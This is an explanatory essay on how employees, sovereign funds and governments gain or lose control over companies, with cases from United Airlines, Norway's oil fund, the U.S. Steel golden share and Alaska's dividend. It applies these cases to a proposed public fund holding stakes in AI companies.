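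Employees owned 55 percent of United Airlines but could not elect most of its board. According to the company, the voting shares in the employee plan carried no vote for directors. The pilots' union, the machinists' union and the salaried staff each filled one of the twelve seats through separate special shares. The unions also helped choose four independent directors, and ordinary shareholders elected the other five. But the unions could veto mergers and senior appointments, which gave them more power than their board seats alone.

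NCEO's *United Airlines, ESOPs, and Employee Ownership* reports that in the first full year of employee ownership, employee grievances fell by 74 percent and teams of workers tried to solve problems that involved several departments. United disbanded the teams after a year. By the first half of 1998, it ranked ninth out of ten major American airlines for punctuality and last for baggage handling. Profits had risen, but Kochan cites an estimate that 90 percent of the increase came from the pay cuts, tax benefits, growing demand for air travel and cheaper short-haul flying.

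In 1997, after United's top 600 executives had received large bonuses, its pilots rejected a pay deal by four to one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Merits of Employee Ownership Tested at United* reports that the mechanics had rejected theirs a week earlier. The pilots' leader, who also sat on United's board, said his union would stop cooperating with management on joint projects. United had offered raises of 3 percent in each of the first two years. It eventually agreed to 5 percent, and to restore the old pay levels in 2000.

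The pilots could gain by fighting their own company for higher pay because they shared the cost of a raise with every other shareholder. If they owned a quarter of United, a raise that moved $100 million from profits to their pay would reduce the value of their shares by about $25 million, leaving them $75 million better off. Even a raise for everyone in the plan would cost its members only 55 cents for each dollar they gained.

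Kochan also blames the way the deal came about. Investment bankers concentrated on the finances, and nobody settled how managers and unions would work together afterwards. The pilots wanted influence over strategy, while the machinists mainly wanted job security. Non-union staff had no representatives in the negotiations, and some resented having the plan forced on them.

The pilots had considerable leverage before they owned shares. Their 1985 strike shut down the airline and forced a compromise. In 2000 they slowed work during another pay dispute, which helped cause severe delays, and won a raise that set a new standard for the industry. NCEO points out that pilots at other major airlines won similar increases without owning their companies, because an airline can't replace its pilots.

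The 1994 deal gave United's unions a different kind of influence, a veto over who ran the company. In 1998 the chief operating officer resigned after the board said he had lost the unions' support and would not become chief executive. The unions' choice, Jim Goodwin, got the job, but he was not necessarily a better choice for the company. He led a failed attempt to buy US Airways, which FlightGlobal says contributed to United's later crisis.

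United's share price collapsed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The plan's trustee began selling the workers' shares in September 2002, at $2.36 each, and United filed for bankruptcy that December. In *Summers v. State Street Bank & Trust Company* (2006), Judge Richard Posner pointed out that United's troubles had threatened workers' jobs and savings at the same time.

Employee ownership probably didn't cause United's bankruptcy, since US Airways went bankrupt too and most other large airlines were losing money. But the bankruptcy ended the workers' control rights. They would keep their board seats and vetoes only while they owned at least 20 percent of United, and Kochan had expected that to last until about 2019. In March 2003 the trustee, trying to save what was left of the workers' money, sold enough of their shares to take them below 20 percent.

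### Board seats without shares

German workers can have seats on a company's board without owning shares in it. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and approves major investments. Workers elect a third of its members at companies with more than 500 employees, and half at those with more than 2,000. At companies in the latter group, the shareholders normally choose the chair, who can break ties.

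The effect of these seats is hard to measure by comparing companies of different sizes, but a change in German law allowed a better test. Until August 1994, most German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats, even if they had fewer than 500 employees. The change exempted new corporations below that size but required existing ones to keep their worker directors permanently. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change.

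*Labor in the Boardroom* found that worker directors had no effect on wages or on labour's share of the companies' income. It also found that they didn't discourage investment, contrary to the fear that owners invest less when they have to share control. The paper's 2019 version estimated that companies with worker directors had 40 to 50 percent more fixed capital, such as buildings and machines, and outsourced less of their work.

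Studies of Nordic countries have also found small effects. In Norway, Christine Blandhol and colleagues reported in 2020 that companies with worker directors paid more, but mainly because they were larger and more likely to have unions. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer found that a 1991 Finnish law giving workers representation in companies with at least 150 employees produced at most small improvements in pay, job security and other measures of job quality.

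One likely reason is that shareholders can outvote a minority of worker directors. In the bargaining example, these directors wouldn't change the firm's position if talks failed. Worker directors can still learn about plans early and argue against them, which might save some jobs without affecting pay. German unions also negotiate many wages outside the boardroom, so worker directors may have had little left to change. These studies don't show what workers could do with a majority of the seats or a veto, and the German companies in the 1994 comparison were mostly unlisted.

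### The staff revolt at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI employees got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Many of them had a financial stake in the company, but that stake gave them no vote on who sat on the board.

But the employees' shares did give them a reason to act. Investors were about to buy some of those shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but Fortune (2023) reported that they had not yet sent the money. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the lead investor, Thrive Capital, was going ahead with the purchase on the assumption that Altman would return. The money can't explain every signature, since many employees may also have trusted Altman or disliked how the board had treated him.

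If AI could have done the work of OpenAI's employees, the board could have let them go, even though they would have had just as much money at stake. Without shares, fewer employees might have signed the letter, but those who did could still have moved to Microsoft and left OpenAI with almost nobody to run it. The shares helped unite the employees, but nearly all of their power over the board came from their scarce skills and Microsoft's job offer. None of it came from shareholder votes, so their shares alone would not give them comparable power after automation.

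### Shareholders who work elsewhere

Giving shares only to AI companies' employees would leave out almost everyone whose job AI might replace. If OpenAI had given its staff 10 percent of the company at its 2023 valuation, the average employee would have received about $11 million, and the rest of the public would have received nothing. An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) would cover even fewer people as AI replaced the company's own workers, because the company would buy back their shares when they left.

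Shares in a company other than the worker's employer can also be safer. United's workers lost savings when their jobs were at risk, but shares in an AI company may rise in value as its products replace other companies' workers. Shares in the company that makes the AI would protect a call-centre worker better than shares in the call centre.

A citizen who owned shares in an AI company but didn't work there would have no work to withhold, so she couldn't pressure it as United's pilots and OpenAI's engineers pressured their employers. She also might not want the company to protect its staff. If citizens owned 55 percent of the company and it saved $100 million by replacing its employees, they would gain $55 million between them. Their votes would protect those employees only if enough citizens cared about them or expected similar treatment at their own workplaces.

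A citizens' body could use some of the powers that United's unions had, such as appointing directors or vetoing a merger, even if AI flew every plane. But United's employees obtained these rights partly by accepting pay cuts, which were valuable only because United still needed their labour. Citizens would likewise have more to offer for such rights while companies and governments still depended on their work. They would also need a charter that preserved the rights if a fund manager sold some of their shares, because United's workers lost their rights when a trustee sold too many of their shares.

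## Choosing the control rights of a public fund

A public fund can own a large stake on behalf of a whole population and vote it as one shareholder, so nobody has to organise millions of small owners. Its influence then depends on the rights that come with its shares:

| Right | What the fund could stop | What it could start | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares without votes | Almost nothing | Nothing | If the fund dislikes a decision, it can only complain or sell |
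| Ordinary votes | Mergers and charter changes, with enough allies | A campaign for new directors | The price of the shares, and staff to study the votes |
| Board seats | Anything the board decides, if the fund fills half the seats | A discussion, or a new policy if the fund fills most seats | Directors must serve the company even when citizens would prefer something else |
| A golden share | The decisions it names | Nothing directly | Little or no purchase price, but investors may pay less for the other shares |
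| Vetoes attached to a larger stake | The decisions they name, such as dilution, relocation or the release of a dangerous model | Nothing directly | The price of the stake, delays, and disputes over what each veto covers |

A golden share has little or no economic value but lets its holder veto specified decisions. The holder can't order the company to do anything, but a company that needs the holder's consent may offer something in return.

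### Norway's small stake in everything

Norway's oil fund is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. It was worth 22.7 trillion kroner, or about $2.3 trillion, at the end of June 2026, according to *The investments* by Norges Bank Investment Management, the division of Norway's central bank that runs the fund. Shares made up 72 percent of the fund, and technology companies accounted for almost a third of those shares. The fund owns an average of 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies, and its 1.28 percent stake in Nvidia was worth $62 billion, according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026).

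Norway's finance ministry limits how much of a company's voting stock the fund may own. Norges Bank's *The ownership limit for the Government Pension Fund* (2008), a letter to the ministry, traces the limit from 1 percent at the start to 3 percent in 2000 and later 5 percent. The bank asked for 15 percent because the fund was growing quickly, and the ministry set the limit at 10 percent.

The limit exists to keep the fund a "financial" investor, which buys shares for their returns, rather than a "strategic" one, which directs companies. For the same reason, the bank said it would not let its staff join company boards. But it also argued that the percentage matters less than how an investor uses its influence.

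Norway's fund voted on 75,757 resolutions at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026. By default it supports the company, as Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting records* explains, but it can oppose a board that doesn't meet its standards. It publishes its votes five days before a meeting where possible, and gives its reasons when it votes against the board.

Publishing the fund's votes early gives other investors time to follow. Storebrand Asset Management, a Norwegian fund manager, cites a study that found these announcements increased votes against management by an average of 2.7 percent. If the figure is in percentage points, an announcement moves more votes than the fund itself casts at a company where it has an average-sized holding.

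The fund also lends shares to other investors, who can vote them during the loan. About 8 percent of its shares were on loan at the end of June 2026. Its *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global* requires it to keep at least one voting share in each company for every shareholder meeting. One share is enough to express an opinion but not to affect a result, so a fund that wanted leverage would have to recall its loaned shares before important votes.

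Even the Norwegian fund's full holding in a company is often too small to decide a vote. In November 2025 the fund announced that it would oppose a Tesla pay deal worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk. The fund was Tesla's sixth-largest outside investor, but Reuters' *Norwegian opposition complicates Musk's path to $1 trillion pay deal* (2025) still predicted that Musk would win, partly because Texas law let him vote his own shares. Two days after the fund's announcement, shareholders approved the deal with more than 75 percent of the votes.

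The fund has even less influence at SpaceX, where it owns 0.05 percent and Musk controls the vote. Hiru News' *Mighty Norway wealth fund warns of erosion in shareholder rights* reports that the fund's chief governance officer, Carine Smith Ihenacho, warned in a Reuters interview that shareholder rights were weakening in America, Britain, Europe and Hong Kong. The fund had still bought SpaceX shares, in line with the company's weight in the fund's index. A founder has little reason to offer better voting rights to an investor that will probably buy the shares regardless.

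### The suspended ethics rules

Norway's fund can also refuse to own a company on ethical grounds. Before November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies to exclude, and Norges Bank made the decision. The fund has excluded Boeing, Airbus, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin because they make parts for nuclear weapons. In 2025 it sold its shares in Caterpillar over the use of the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories, and exited half of its Israeli holdings.

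The council then planned to examine Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) reports that finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared the fund might have to sell them. The seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15 percent of the fund's shares, so it could no longer closely track the world market without them. The United States had also objected publicly to the Caterpillar sale.

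Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reports that Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 on November 4, 2025, to review the oil fund's ethics rules and stop new exclusions in the meantime. The governing Labour Party needed votes from the centre-right opposition because its usual allies on the left objected. Greens leader Arild Hermstad said the decision meant that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want".

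It is unclear how likely a sale was. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said the technology holdings had never been at risk (Bloomberg, *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says*, 2025). The council could only recommend a sale, and Norges Bank could have refused. But the bank would then have openly disagreed with the council over some of the fund's largest holdings.

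Either way, Norway had more to lose from a sale than the companies did, because other investors would have bought the shares. A sale would have left Norway's fund less diversified, and the government expected the fund to pay for about 27 percent of its 2026 budget. A country that financed its public services mainly from AI shares would find it even harder to threaten a sale.

The suspension didn't stop the fund from voting. Under the temporary rules, the council still monitors companies and can tell the bank which ones to approach, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The bank can talk to those companies, vote against their boards, or sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate.

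The review committee reported on October 15, 2026. Its chair was Svein Gjedrem, who as central bank governor had signed the 2008 letter about the ownership limit. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) describes the main recommendations:

- Norges Bank should normally try to change a company's behaviour first, and keep exclusion for cases where this fails.
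- The council should go on judging whether companies pose serious ethical risks, but the bank alone should choose what to do about them.
- The fund should be able to buy shares in nuclear-weapons producers from countries that are allied with Norway and recognised as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- The bank should continue to publish which companies it excludes and why.

The nuclear proposal drew most of the criticism. The Greens and the Socialist Left opposed it, and the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, Norway's News in English, 2026). The government said it would consult on the report before making its own proposal.

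If Norway adopts the plan, the fund will rely more on persuasion at companies like Microsoft, where it will still have only one or two percent of the votes and no directors. Norwegians did direct their fund in this dispute through their elected parliament, which chose to protect the fund's investments.

### Ten percent of Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, an American chipmaker that was losing money. It got 433 million shares for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. That is a far larger share than Norway owns of almost any company, but the government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions.

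That promise makes the directors harder to outvote. If the government and holders of another 70 percent of Intel's shares vote, opponents of a board proposal need 40 of those 70 percentage points to defeat it. They would need only 30 if the government voted with them.

CFA Institute's *How US State Capital Is Reshaping Strategic Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the stake nevertheless makes it harder for Intel to give up manufacturing and concentrate on designing chips. The deal supports this claim, because for five years it lets the government buy about another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. If the shares were trading at $40, the government could buy 240 million of them for about $4.8 billion less than they were worth, at the expense of other shareholders. Intel could still sell the factories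 if a buyer offered enough to cover this loss.

### One share in U.S. Steel

The US government has substantial control over U.S. Steel, although it owns almost none of the company's economic value. Japan's Nippon Steel needed government approval to buy the company for about $14.9 billion, and got it in June 2025 after agreeing to give the government a golden share. The share cost taxpayers nothing and pays no dividends.

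Under the U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel, the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, or transfer production or jobs abroad. Some plant closures also need consent, and the president can appoint one director. Nippon promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028 and needs consent to invest less. Because Nippon had already agreed to invest that amount, this veto helps the government require action as well as block it.

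The government soon used this power. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told about 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop processing steel, though the company would keep paying them. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the president would use the golden share to block the move, and U.S. Steel reversed the decision within days. Owning ten percent of the ordinary shares would not have let the government block it, because shareholders don't vote on whether to idle a plant.

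The share gives steelworkers no direct say. The charter requires the consent of Donald Trump or someone he chooses while he is president, and of two government departments afterwards. A president could protect a plant in a state he needed to win and let another close. Workers could respond only in a presidential election, where steel would be one issue among many.

### China's 1 percent stakes

Chinese officials have combined small stakes in internet companies with board seats and vetoes. State-backed investors buy what China calls special management shares, usually 1 percent of a company's main business in China. In 2020, one of them paid about $1.5 million for 1 percent of the company that operates Weibo, a social network, and received one of three board seats and vetoes over some decisions about content and financing. The following year, a state-backed investor took 1 percent of a Beijing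 subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors.

At Weibo, the vetoes matter more than the board seat because the other two directors can outvote the one who holds it. The seat is probably useful mainly for learning about decisions before the company makes them.

It is hard to tell how much power the Chinese state gains from its 1 percent stakes. Its regulators can already suspend an app or fine its owner, and a company might obey a state director because of those powers, whatever its charter says. An independent citizens' fund with the same 1 percent could have much less influence. Chinese citizens also have no way to direct the state's votes.

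### Deciding what a veto should cover

Issuing new shares, which dilutes existing owners, is the easiest of these decisions to define, because a company either does it or doesn't. But a veto over new shares could stop a young company from raising money it needs. If a fund owned 10 percent, a right to buy a tenth of every new issue would protect its percentage without blocking the sale, provided the fund had enough cash.

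Relocation is harder to define. The best-known protection against it is a special German law that requires two-thirds of Volkswagen's supervisory board to approve building or moving a factory. Workers' representatives hold half the seats, so they can block a move if they stay united. The German state of Lower Saxony usually has two of the other seats. It also holds 20 percent of the votes, which lets it block major charter changes by itself because they need more than 80 percent support.

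In 2024 Volkswagen considered closing factories in Germany for the first time. After strikes and long negotiations, it agreed in December to avoid immediate closures but also to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030. The strikes may have mattered as much as the board seats. Larch's founder could likewise cut jobs without relocating, so a fund that wanted to protect employment would need a veto over large job cuts as well as relocation.

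A veto over releasing a dangerous AI model requires the most judgment. In 2025, Delaware's attorney general negotiated conditions that let a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation stop OpenAI from releasing a model. A public fund with this power would need the company's test results and specialists who could understand them, because otherwise it would have to trust the company or block models blindly. It would also need a deadline for its decision, so that it couldn't delay a harmless model until the company offered it something.

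A broad veto would give the fund more bargaining power, as the veto over running AI did for the workers in the earlier example, but investors would demand better terms before investing. They would demand less if the fund could veto only models that failed agreed safety tests, but the fund would then have less leverage over jobs.

### What 10 percent of the votes can block

Suppose a public fund has 10% of the votes at each of five AI companies, none of which is controlled by a founder. One company proposes a merger that the fund opposes. The fund's influence over the outcome depends on the company's voting rule and on how many other shareholders vote.

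Some rules count only the votes cast. If a proposal needs a fraction *q* of those votes and only the fund opposes it, with 10 votes, the other shareholders must cast at least 10*q* / (1 − *q*) votes in favour. That is 20 votes under a two-thirds rule. A simple majority needs more than 10, because a tie fails. The other shareholders normally cast far more than 20 of their 90 votes, so the fund can't block a proposal alone under these rules.

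Other rules require a majority or two-thirds of all the votes that exist. An abstention then has the same effect as a vote against. The table gives the number of other shareholders' votes the fund needs on its side to defeat the merger, if everyone else who votes supports it:

| Votes cast by others, out of 90 | Majority of votes cast | Two-thirds of votes cast | Majority of all votes | Two-thirds of all votes |
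|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 24 | 40 | 24 |
| 70 | 30 | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| 50 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strictest rule, the merger needs 67 votes, and the fund has 10. If 20 of the other votes are missing, the fund needs only four more votes against the merger to block it. If the others cast between 57 and 66 votes, all in favour, the fund alone decides the result. If they cast fewer than 57, the merger fails even with the fund's support.

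Delaware law generally requires a majority of all voting shares for a merger, and some companies' charters require two-thirds for certain changes. Low turnout could therefore give a fund with a 10 percent stake an effective veto over a few large decisions. The company would try to prevent that by urging more shareholders to vote.

A founder with 60 votes would greatly weaken the fund, which could no longer block proposals that need only a simple majority. Under a rule requiring two-thirds of all votes, the founder would need seven of the 30 votes that neither side held, so the fund could block a proposal only if the holders of at least 24 of those votes abstained or opposed the founder.

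The fund can also pass its own proposals more easily when other shareholders don't vote. If it holds 10 of 100 votes and other shareholders cast only 70 of the remaining 90, it needs 31 of those 70 to win an ordinary yes-or-no vote, instead of the 41 it would need if everyone voted. Many large American companies let investors who have held 3 percent of the shares for three years put a few board candidates on the company's ballot, so the fund wouldn't have to pay for a separate one. But shareholders of a Delaware company can't change its charter unless the board proposes the change first.

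No voting rule would let the fund block a round of layoffs or the release of a model, because neither normally goes to shareholders. The board sets a company's strategy, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's voting guidelines, *Retningslinjer for stemmegivning*. To block either, the fund would have to replace directors or obtain a veto over such decisions.

If the fund owned shares in all five companies, it would lose less money when one of them delayed a model out of caution. Suppose a delay costs one company $1 billion, and the other four gain $600 million from customers who switch to them. An investor with 10 percent of the first company alone would lose $100 million. A fund with 10 percent of each company would lose the same $100 million but gain $60 million from the other four, for a net loss of $40 million. But the fund would also gain if the five companies competed less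 and charged customers more, which is the American Action Forum's worry about government directors.

### The case for a passive fund

A fund that just buys an index is cheap to run and doesn't have to guess which AI company will win. Norway's fund isn't entirely passive, but the Norwegian government says its index accounts for more than 99 percent of the historical variation in the fund's returns. Running the fund cost 0.04 percent of its value, or about $1 billion, in the year to June 2026. Over ten years it beat the index by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, so its managers' choices added something, but most of the gains came from owning the market.

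Passive ownership can also reassure companies and foreign governments. Norges Bank's 2008 letter mentions fears that some governments' funds were secretive and unpredictable. A fund that never tried to direct companies would be less likely to provoke such fears. It would also give politicians fewer chances to place friends on boards or save unprofitable factories before an election. These are good reasons for a fund to stay passive if it exists only to provide income, like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend.

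A fund that buys shares passively can still vote them actively. Spending another $100 million a year on analysts and campaigns to elect new directors would cost a fund of Norway's size less than 0.005 percent of its value. The larger cost would come from winning votes that reduced profits. If a fund that owned 10 percent of a company persuaded it to give up $1 billion to save jobs, the fund would lose $100 million and the other shareholders $900 million. Citizens might think the jobs were worth the fund's loss, but the other shareholders would have strong reason to fight the fund or avoid companies it could influence.

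A public fund that promised never to oppose a board would avoid those fights. It would also give citizens no leverage, because directors could refuse their demands and still count on the fund's votes.

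## Protecting a public fund from capture

A public fund that is willing to vote against directors gives politicians and companies a reason to try to control it. A president could use its votes to help political allies, and AI companies could warn the government that strict rules would lower the value of the public's shares. A legislature could spend the fund's income, and officials could steal its assets. These are all forms of **capture**, in which a fund or public body serves the politicians, managers or companies it should be independent of.

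### The president and the Sanders commission

The Sanders bill would give the fund's votes to an Independent Commission for Democratic AI inside the Treasury Department. The president would nominate its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders. Under the U.S. Senate text, the Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and for the members representing labour, AI expertise and public safety. The Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the vice-chair and for the members with experience in fund management and privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party.

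A U.S. Senate summary of the bill describes the names as bipartisan, but the minority party gets no list. If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, its leaders would write all seven lists. They would have to leave three seats to people outside the party, but they could choose independents who agreed with them. The bill also doesn't set the length of a list, so a congressional leader could make the choice by submitting one name or leave most of it to the president by submitting thirty.

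The bill would give commissioners five-year terms but doesn't stagger them, so one president could fill the whole commission at once. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the same words in another law. President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because keeping them didn't suit his administration's priorities. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) held, six to three, that he could fire them. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it.

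The fund's commissioners could argue that the ruling doesn't cover them, because the Court relied on the FTC's powers to write binding rules, judge cases and sue companies. The commission would have none of these powers and would vote shares as any investor does. But the Court also counted carrying out Congress's instructions against private parties as executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The commission's work looks a lot like that, because it would use shares that companies had to hand over to pursue goals set by Congress, even against the wishes of other shareholders.

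Members of the Federal Reserve's board kept their protection in a second case decided that day, *Trump v. Cook*, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains. The Court based this exception on the history of American central banking, which a new AI fund doesn't share. Talking Points Memo quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's view that the exception is in "serious tension" with the FTC ruling.

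If judges struck down the commissioners' protection from being fired, they would probably leave the rest of the law in place, as the Court has done in similar cases. The fund would keep its votes, but the president could fire the commissioners who cast them. Suppose four commissioners want to replace the directors of an AI company run by the president's friend, and three want to keep them. If the president fires two of the four, the directors stay by a vote of three to two, before the Senate has confirmed any new commissioners.

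The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners to be present or a supermajority to agree. A supermajority rule would stop a president from using the fund's votes, but he could still block their use. If every decision needed five votes, the president's three supporters couldn't vote the fund's shares for his friend's directors. But the two remaining opponents couldn't vote against them either, and the private shareholders could re-elect the directors.

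Congress could also give the shares to a trust outside the government. The Supreme Court noted that Congress has chartered bodies such as Georgetown University without giving them executive power. But in a 1995 case, it treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government appointed most of its directors. For a trust to be safely outside the president's control, someone else would probably have to choose its trustees.

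### A government that owns the companies it regulates

Public ownership could also give AI companies more influence over the government. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security), by Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, argues that public ownership would encourage officials to loosen rules, suppress competition and tolerate the exploitation of workers. If Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the fund's stake would double, so the fund's managers would have the same reason as private investors to support more chip sales.

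One reply is that taxation creates the same interest, because a government that taxes profits loses money when a rule reduces them. The American corporate tax rate is 21 percent, so a safety rule that cost AI companies $10 billion in profit could cost the Treasury $2.1 billion. If a public fund also owned half of the companies, it would bear half of the remaining $7.9 billion loss, and the government's total loss would rise to about $6 billion.

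The reply is right about the kind of interest but misses its size. It also leaves out the taxes that people pay on wages. Suppose a rule moves $10 billion from AI companies' profits to workers' pay, and the government collects 25 cents of every dollar of wages:

| | Change in tax on profits | Change in tax on wages | Change in the fund's share of profits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public fund | −$2.1 billion | +$2.5 billion | None | +$0.4 billion |
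| Fund owns half of the companies | −$2.1 billion | +$2.5 billion | −$3.95 billion | −$3.55 billion |

The government gains slightly when workers do better at the companies' expense, but the fund would turn that gain into a loss. A profits tax of about 60 percent would have the same effect, but American policymakers could tax AI without setting the rate that high.

Schneier on Security cites Norway as a warning because its fund's large holdings in oil companies haven't made those companies greener, and the country's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. This evidence is ambiguous, because Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and would depend on them even if its fund owned no oil shares. The fund's suspension of its ethics rules to avoid selling shares in Big Tech companies is a closer parallel to a public AI fund, since Norway collects little tax from those companies.

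The essay proposes separating money from control. It favours a tax to raise the money, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed charge on data centres' energy use, and publicly run AI models to put pressure on private ones. Switzerland already has such a model, Apertus, whose workings are public but which can't match the best commercial models. A good public model would give people an alternative to private ones, but not a vote on what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

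The Sanders bill gives the fund some protection from AI companies. The fund couldn't bail out a failing AI company, although Congress could still do so with other money. Commissioners couldn't own AI shares. They also couldn't work for a large AI company in the two years before they serve or the five years after, but they could still join a law firm that the companies hire.

A fund could also reduce the conflict by owning a small part of every company instead of half of a few. Suppose a security rule costs AI companies $10 billion but saves other businesses $15 billion in damage from cyberattacks. Ignoring taxes, a fund that owned half of each AI company would lose $5 billion, while one that owned a tenth of every business would gain $500 million. But broad holdings wouldn't protect workers, because job cuts can raise profits throughout the economy. The fund would also have far fewer votes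 at each AI company.

### Alaska's dividend and the state budget

Alaska shows what can happen to a public fund when a government needs its income. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. They wanted to save for the future and keep politicians from wasting large oil revenues. The state can invest the fund's principal, meaning the money paid into it, but can't spend it without another amendment. The 1976 amendment left the use of the income to later laws.

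In 1980 the legislature decided to pay residents a yearly dividend that grew with the time they had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court rejected this as unequal treatment, so the first payments, in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone eligible. For later dividends, the state added up the fund's income over five years, took 21 percent of the total and divided half of that among residents. This came to slightly more than half of an average year's income.

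The formula survived for more than three decades. In 1999, when legislators asked voters whether the state should use some of the fund's earnings to help pay for government, about 83 percent said no. The vote was only advisory, but the dividend remained safe until oil revenue collapsed in the mid-2010s.

In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters vote but didn't try. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what the formula promised. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature guarantee the dividend by law.

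In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs. The state constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted legislators to weigh every use of public money each year. The court found that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not income coming out of it. The dividend therefore had to compete with schools and hospitals in every budget, regardless of the formula.

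The legislature began using the fund's earnings to balance the budget in 2018, and politicians now set the dividend themselves, according to Fortune (2025). The state withdraws a percentage of the fund's value each year and divides it between dividends and public services. In the year to June 2026 it withdrew $3.8 billion. The $1,000 dividend for 2025 cost about $685 million, less than a fifth of that withdrawal.

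In 2026 the governor's budget contained a payment of about $3,650 under the old formula, along with a $1.5 billion deficit. The House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000, Juneau Independent reports. They settled on $1,200, a third of the formula amount. The Juneau Empire found that lawmakers since 2020 had approved larger dividends in election years:

| Year | Payment per person | State election |
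|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs | Yes |

Elections aren't the only explanation, since high oil prices also helped to pay for the larger amounts in 2022 and 2026.

Elected legislators spent the withheld dividend money on services that Alaskans use, in a state without a personal income tax. But reducing everyone's dividend by $2,450 costs a person with an income of $24,500 10% of it, compared with 1% for someone with an income of $245,000. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but they still didn't get them because the legislature controlled the money.

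The constitution has protected the principal much better. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC, 2026) reported that the fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026. About $74 billion was principal and gains on its investments. The rest was in an earnings reserve, which APFC has warned the legislature can spend by a simple majority.

Inflation can erode even the principal, because the amendment protects only its dollar amount and leaves politicians to decide whether to preserve its purchasing power. To keep up with inflation in the year to June 2026, the principal needed an estimated $1.5 billion from the reserve, but the legislature transferred nothing.

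The state's governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the constitution again. Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, opposes simply merging the principal and the reserve, because the state could then keep drawing on the principal when earnings fell short. He would also guarantee residents half of each year's withdrawal. Residents would receive about 29 percent less than under the old formula between 2028 and 2036, but legislators couldn't reduce the payment further. Two-thirds of each house must approve an amendment before it goes to the voters, so legislators would have to agree to give up some of the money they now control.

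### Theft from Malaysia's 1MDB

Najib Razak, then Malaysia's prime minister, helped set up 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) in 2009 to invest for the country's development. He was also finance minister and chaired the fund's board of advisers, and its rules required his written approval for major decisions. 1MDB raised most of its money by borrowing. Goldman Sachs arranged $6.5 billion of bonds for it in 2012 and 2013 and earned about $600 million in fees.

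The US Department of Justice concluded that officials and their associates diverted more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB. The department identified the financier Jho Low, who had no official position at the fund, as a central figure. Money went through companies whose names resembled those of real investment partners and paid for a yacht, paintings and the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Almost $700 million reached Najib's personal bank accounts.

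Malaysia had auditors and prosecutors, but they depended on the people they were checking. The state fund 1MDB replaced its auditors twice in its first five years. In 2015, as journalists published evidence of theft from the fund, Prime Minister Najib Razak replaced the attorney general, and the new one cleared him. Foreign investigators kept working on the case. Malaysian courts convicted Najib only after voters in 2018 removed his coalition from power for the first time since independence.

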